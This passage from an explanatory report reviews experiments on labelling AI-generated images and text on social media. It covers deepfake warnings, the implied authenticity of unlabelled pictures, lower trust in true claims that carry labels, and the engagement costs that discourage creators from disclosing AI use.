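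The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, so any single figure could be off by about 15 percentage points. The fictional setting may also have confused people, since a participant could reasonably think the story was about a corrupt official whether or not the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule this out. A third experiment, about a vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat, gave similar results with a different kind of deepfake.

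As the lower row shows, a false warning cut the share of people who relied on a genuine recording from about 90% to 66%, so a forged mark that triggers a label could do real damage. The general warning also made people doubt the genuine recording more, but it did not help them identify the fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using such warnings at all.

Labels do even less to reduce the influence of AI-written arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as paying student athletes. Telling readers that an AI model had written the message did not significantly change how much it persuaded them. This is less worrying than the deepfake result because an argument can be good whoever wrote it, whereas a confession known to be fabricated is worthless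 as evidence.

### True claims with AI-made pictures

AI labels can make people doubt accurate posts. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that participants were less likely to believe a true claim when its picture carried an AI label, apparently because they read the label as a sign that the claim was false.

To see whether labels improved judgement overall, the researchers calculated a score called sensitivity:

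*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*H* is the share of true claims a person believes, *F* is the share of false claims they believe, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often scores 0, and someone who believes 41% of the true claims and 24% of the false ones scores about 0.48. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. This difference is tiny and barely statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that labels make people worse at telling true claims from false ones, and there is no sign here that labels make them better at it.

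Several other experiments also found that AI labels make people trust content less. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels on AI-made images lowered belief in political news posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. Lin and Zhang tested science posts on 433 people and found that disclosing AI use made correct information less credible. The press release *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026) adds that the labels may also amplify misinformation. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a random sample of British adults, which represents the public better than the usual online volunteers. An AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of a news article but had little other effect.

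In a 2024 experiment by Altay and Gilardi, readers doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated because they assumed that AI had written the whole text. A newspaper that used AI only to tidy a reporter's copy could therefore lose as much trust from the label as a website whose articles are written entirely by AI.

Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found no such harm. Their labels convinced people that AI had made a political image, whether or not it had, but did not change how true they thought the image was, which is how a label about origin should work. The conflict with the other studies remains unresolved. The harm to true claims may also be small for now, because accurate posts with realistic AI images seem to be rare. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough of them, so they wrote true captions for pictures from false posts.

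### What a missing label implies

Implied authenticity is the inference that a picture without a label is real. It resembles the implied truth effect, which Pennycook and colleagues described in 2020. When they attached fact-checking warnings to some false headlines, people rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than they otherwise would have. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* suggested that AI labels might have a similar effect.

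The inference is reasonable if platforms label nearly all AI content. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 realistic pictures, 200 of them made by AI, and the platform never labels a real picture as AI.

| Share of AI pictures without a label | Pictures without a label | AI-made pictures among them | Chance that an unlabelled picture is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 820 | 20 | 98% |
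| 30% | 860 | 60 | 93% |
| 67% | 934 | 134 | 86% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 200 | 80% |

Before a viewer looked for a label, any picture had an 80% chance of being real. In general, if a share *u* of AI pictures has no label, a missing label multiplies the odds that a picture is real by 1/*u*. If 10% are unlabelled, the odds rise tenfold. If 67% are unlabelled, which was roughly the share of deepfakes without a platform label in the September 2026 audit, the odds rise by only about half.

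Even these figures overstate how much a viewer can learn from a missing label, because people who mean to deceive are less likely to disclose. Suppose 150 of the 200 AI pictures are harmless and 50 are deceptive, and the platform labels 40% of the harmless ones and 10% of the deceptive ones. That leaves 935 pictures without a label, of which 45 are deceptive. Finding no label therefore lowers the chance that a picture is a deceptive fake only from 5% to 4.8%.

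*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested whether viewers make this inference. In April 2025, the researchers showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images. One group saw no labels. In the other groups, three of the six AI images were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated how sure they were that the event in each post had taken place, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

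A label lowered the rating of the image that carried it by about 0.09 points (0.27 standard deviations), and the two wordings worked equally well. Seeing labels also raised the rating of unlabelled images by 0.019 points (0.057 standard deviations). The rise was clear for real photographs (0.024) but smaller and not statistically significant for AI images (0.011). Part of this effect was helpful, since people became a little more confident in real photographs.

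A rough calculation from these figures suggests that partial labelling could still do more good than harm. If a platform labels a third of its AI fakes, and seeing those labels raises belief in the rest by the full 0.019, average belief in fakes changes by ⅓ × (−0.091) + ⅔ × 0.019, or about −0.018. The benefit would disappear only if the platform labelled fewer than about 17% of the fakes. This assumes that labels affect belief in unlabelled images by the same amount when they are rarer than in the experiment, which nobody has shown.

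Other studies have found weaker or stronger effects. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong found a total effect close to zero, which they attribute to two reactions that cancelled out. Labelled images led people to assume that unlabelled ones were authentic, but also made them more sceptical in general.

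In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people who saw AI labels on some posts became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. Even if a platform labelled every AI image correctly, viewers could not safely take a missing label as a sign that a post is true, because a real photograph with a false caption would not get an AI label. The researchers suggest that viewers may expect the platform to flag anything false, or that the labels draw their attention away from older forms of deception.

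*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the implied truth effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to viewers. Pennycook and colleagues removed the effect by adding "verified" labels to true headlines. The equivalent for pictures would be a notice that a camera took them. YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" when a video's Content Credentials support it, but few cameras sign their files so far.

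### What disclosure costs creators

Rijsbosch and colleagues found that creators had added 42% of the AI labels on Instagram and 37% of those on TikTok themselves, so it matters whether labels reduce their audience. In surveys, the effect seems small. Wittenberg and colleagues found that the words "AI-generated" barely changed how likely people said they were to engage with a post, and Gamage and colleagues found no effect on engagement.

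Evidence from TikTok suggests a larger negative effect. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) studied posts from after the platform introduced AI disclosures and also ran preregistered experiments. Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement* reports a dataset of 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and Sherlock Communications reports a drop of 7% to 8% in likes. Creators choose which posts to disclose, so some of the gap could come from differences between the posts, but the experiments also found less engagement after disclosure. Carney and colleagues attribute the drop to viewers feeling less connected to a creator who seems to have made less effort. Showing the effort behind a post reduced the drop.

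This gives creators a reason to stay silent. Suppose disclosure reduces a post's likes by 7.5%, and the platform finds and labels one in three undisclosed AI posts. Silence then reduces likes by 2.5% on average. Disclosure is better for the creator only if the platform also reduces the likes on each post it catches by more than another 15 percentage points, for example by recommending it to fewer people.

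Advertisers and charities face the same temptation to leave AI content unlabeled. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* warns that labeling may reduce engagement in the short term, especially for content that relies on authenticity or emotional value.

### Years of scrolling

The experiments probably overstate how often people notice labels. Survey participants are paid to look at each post and know that a question is coming. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also told their participants that the task was to identify false claims. Someone scrolling on a phone may give a post a few seconds and never see a label in the description.

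The samples are also unusual. The German participants had an average age of 31, and only four of the 877 were 65 or older, so the study provides almost no evidence about the older relatives whom the focus groups worried about. Half of the pictures were AI-made, a much larger share than in most feeds, and each person saw them in a single session of about ten minutes.

Nobody knows how viewers will respond after seeing thousands of labels. They may stop noticing them, as people do with cookie notices, which would reduce both the benefits and the side effects. They may get used to AI images and stop assuming that "AI-generated" means false, which would help accurate posts but weaken the warning on deceptive ones. Or they may notice enough labelling mistakes to stop trusting the labels. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 67% of the people who saw only correct labels still believed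 that some AI images had gone unlabelled.

Platforms could settle much of this with data they already hold, and *Lawmakers push for AI labels*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, asks the companies that build and distribute AI media to share more of that data. A platform could show random groups of users different label wordings and positions for a year, then compare how often each group shared posts that fact-checkers later rated false.
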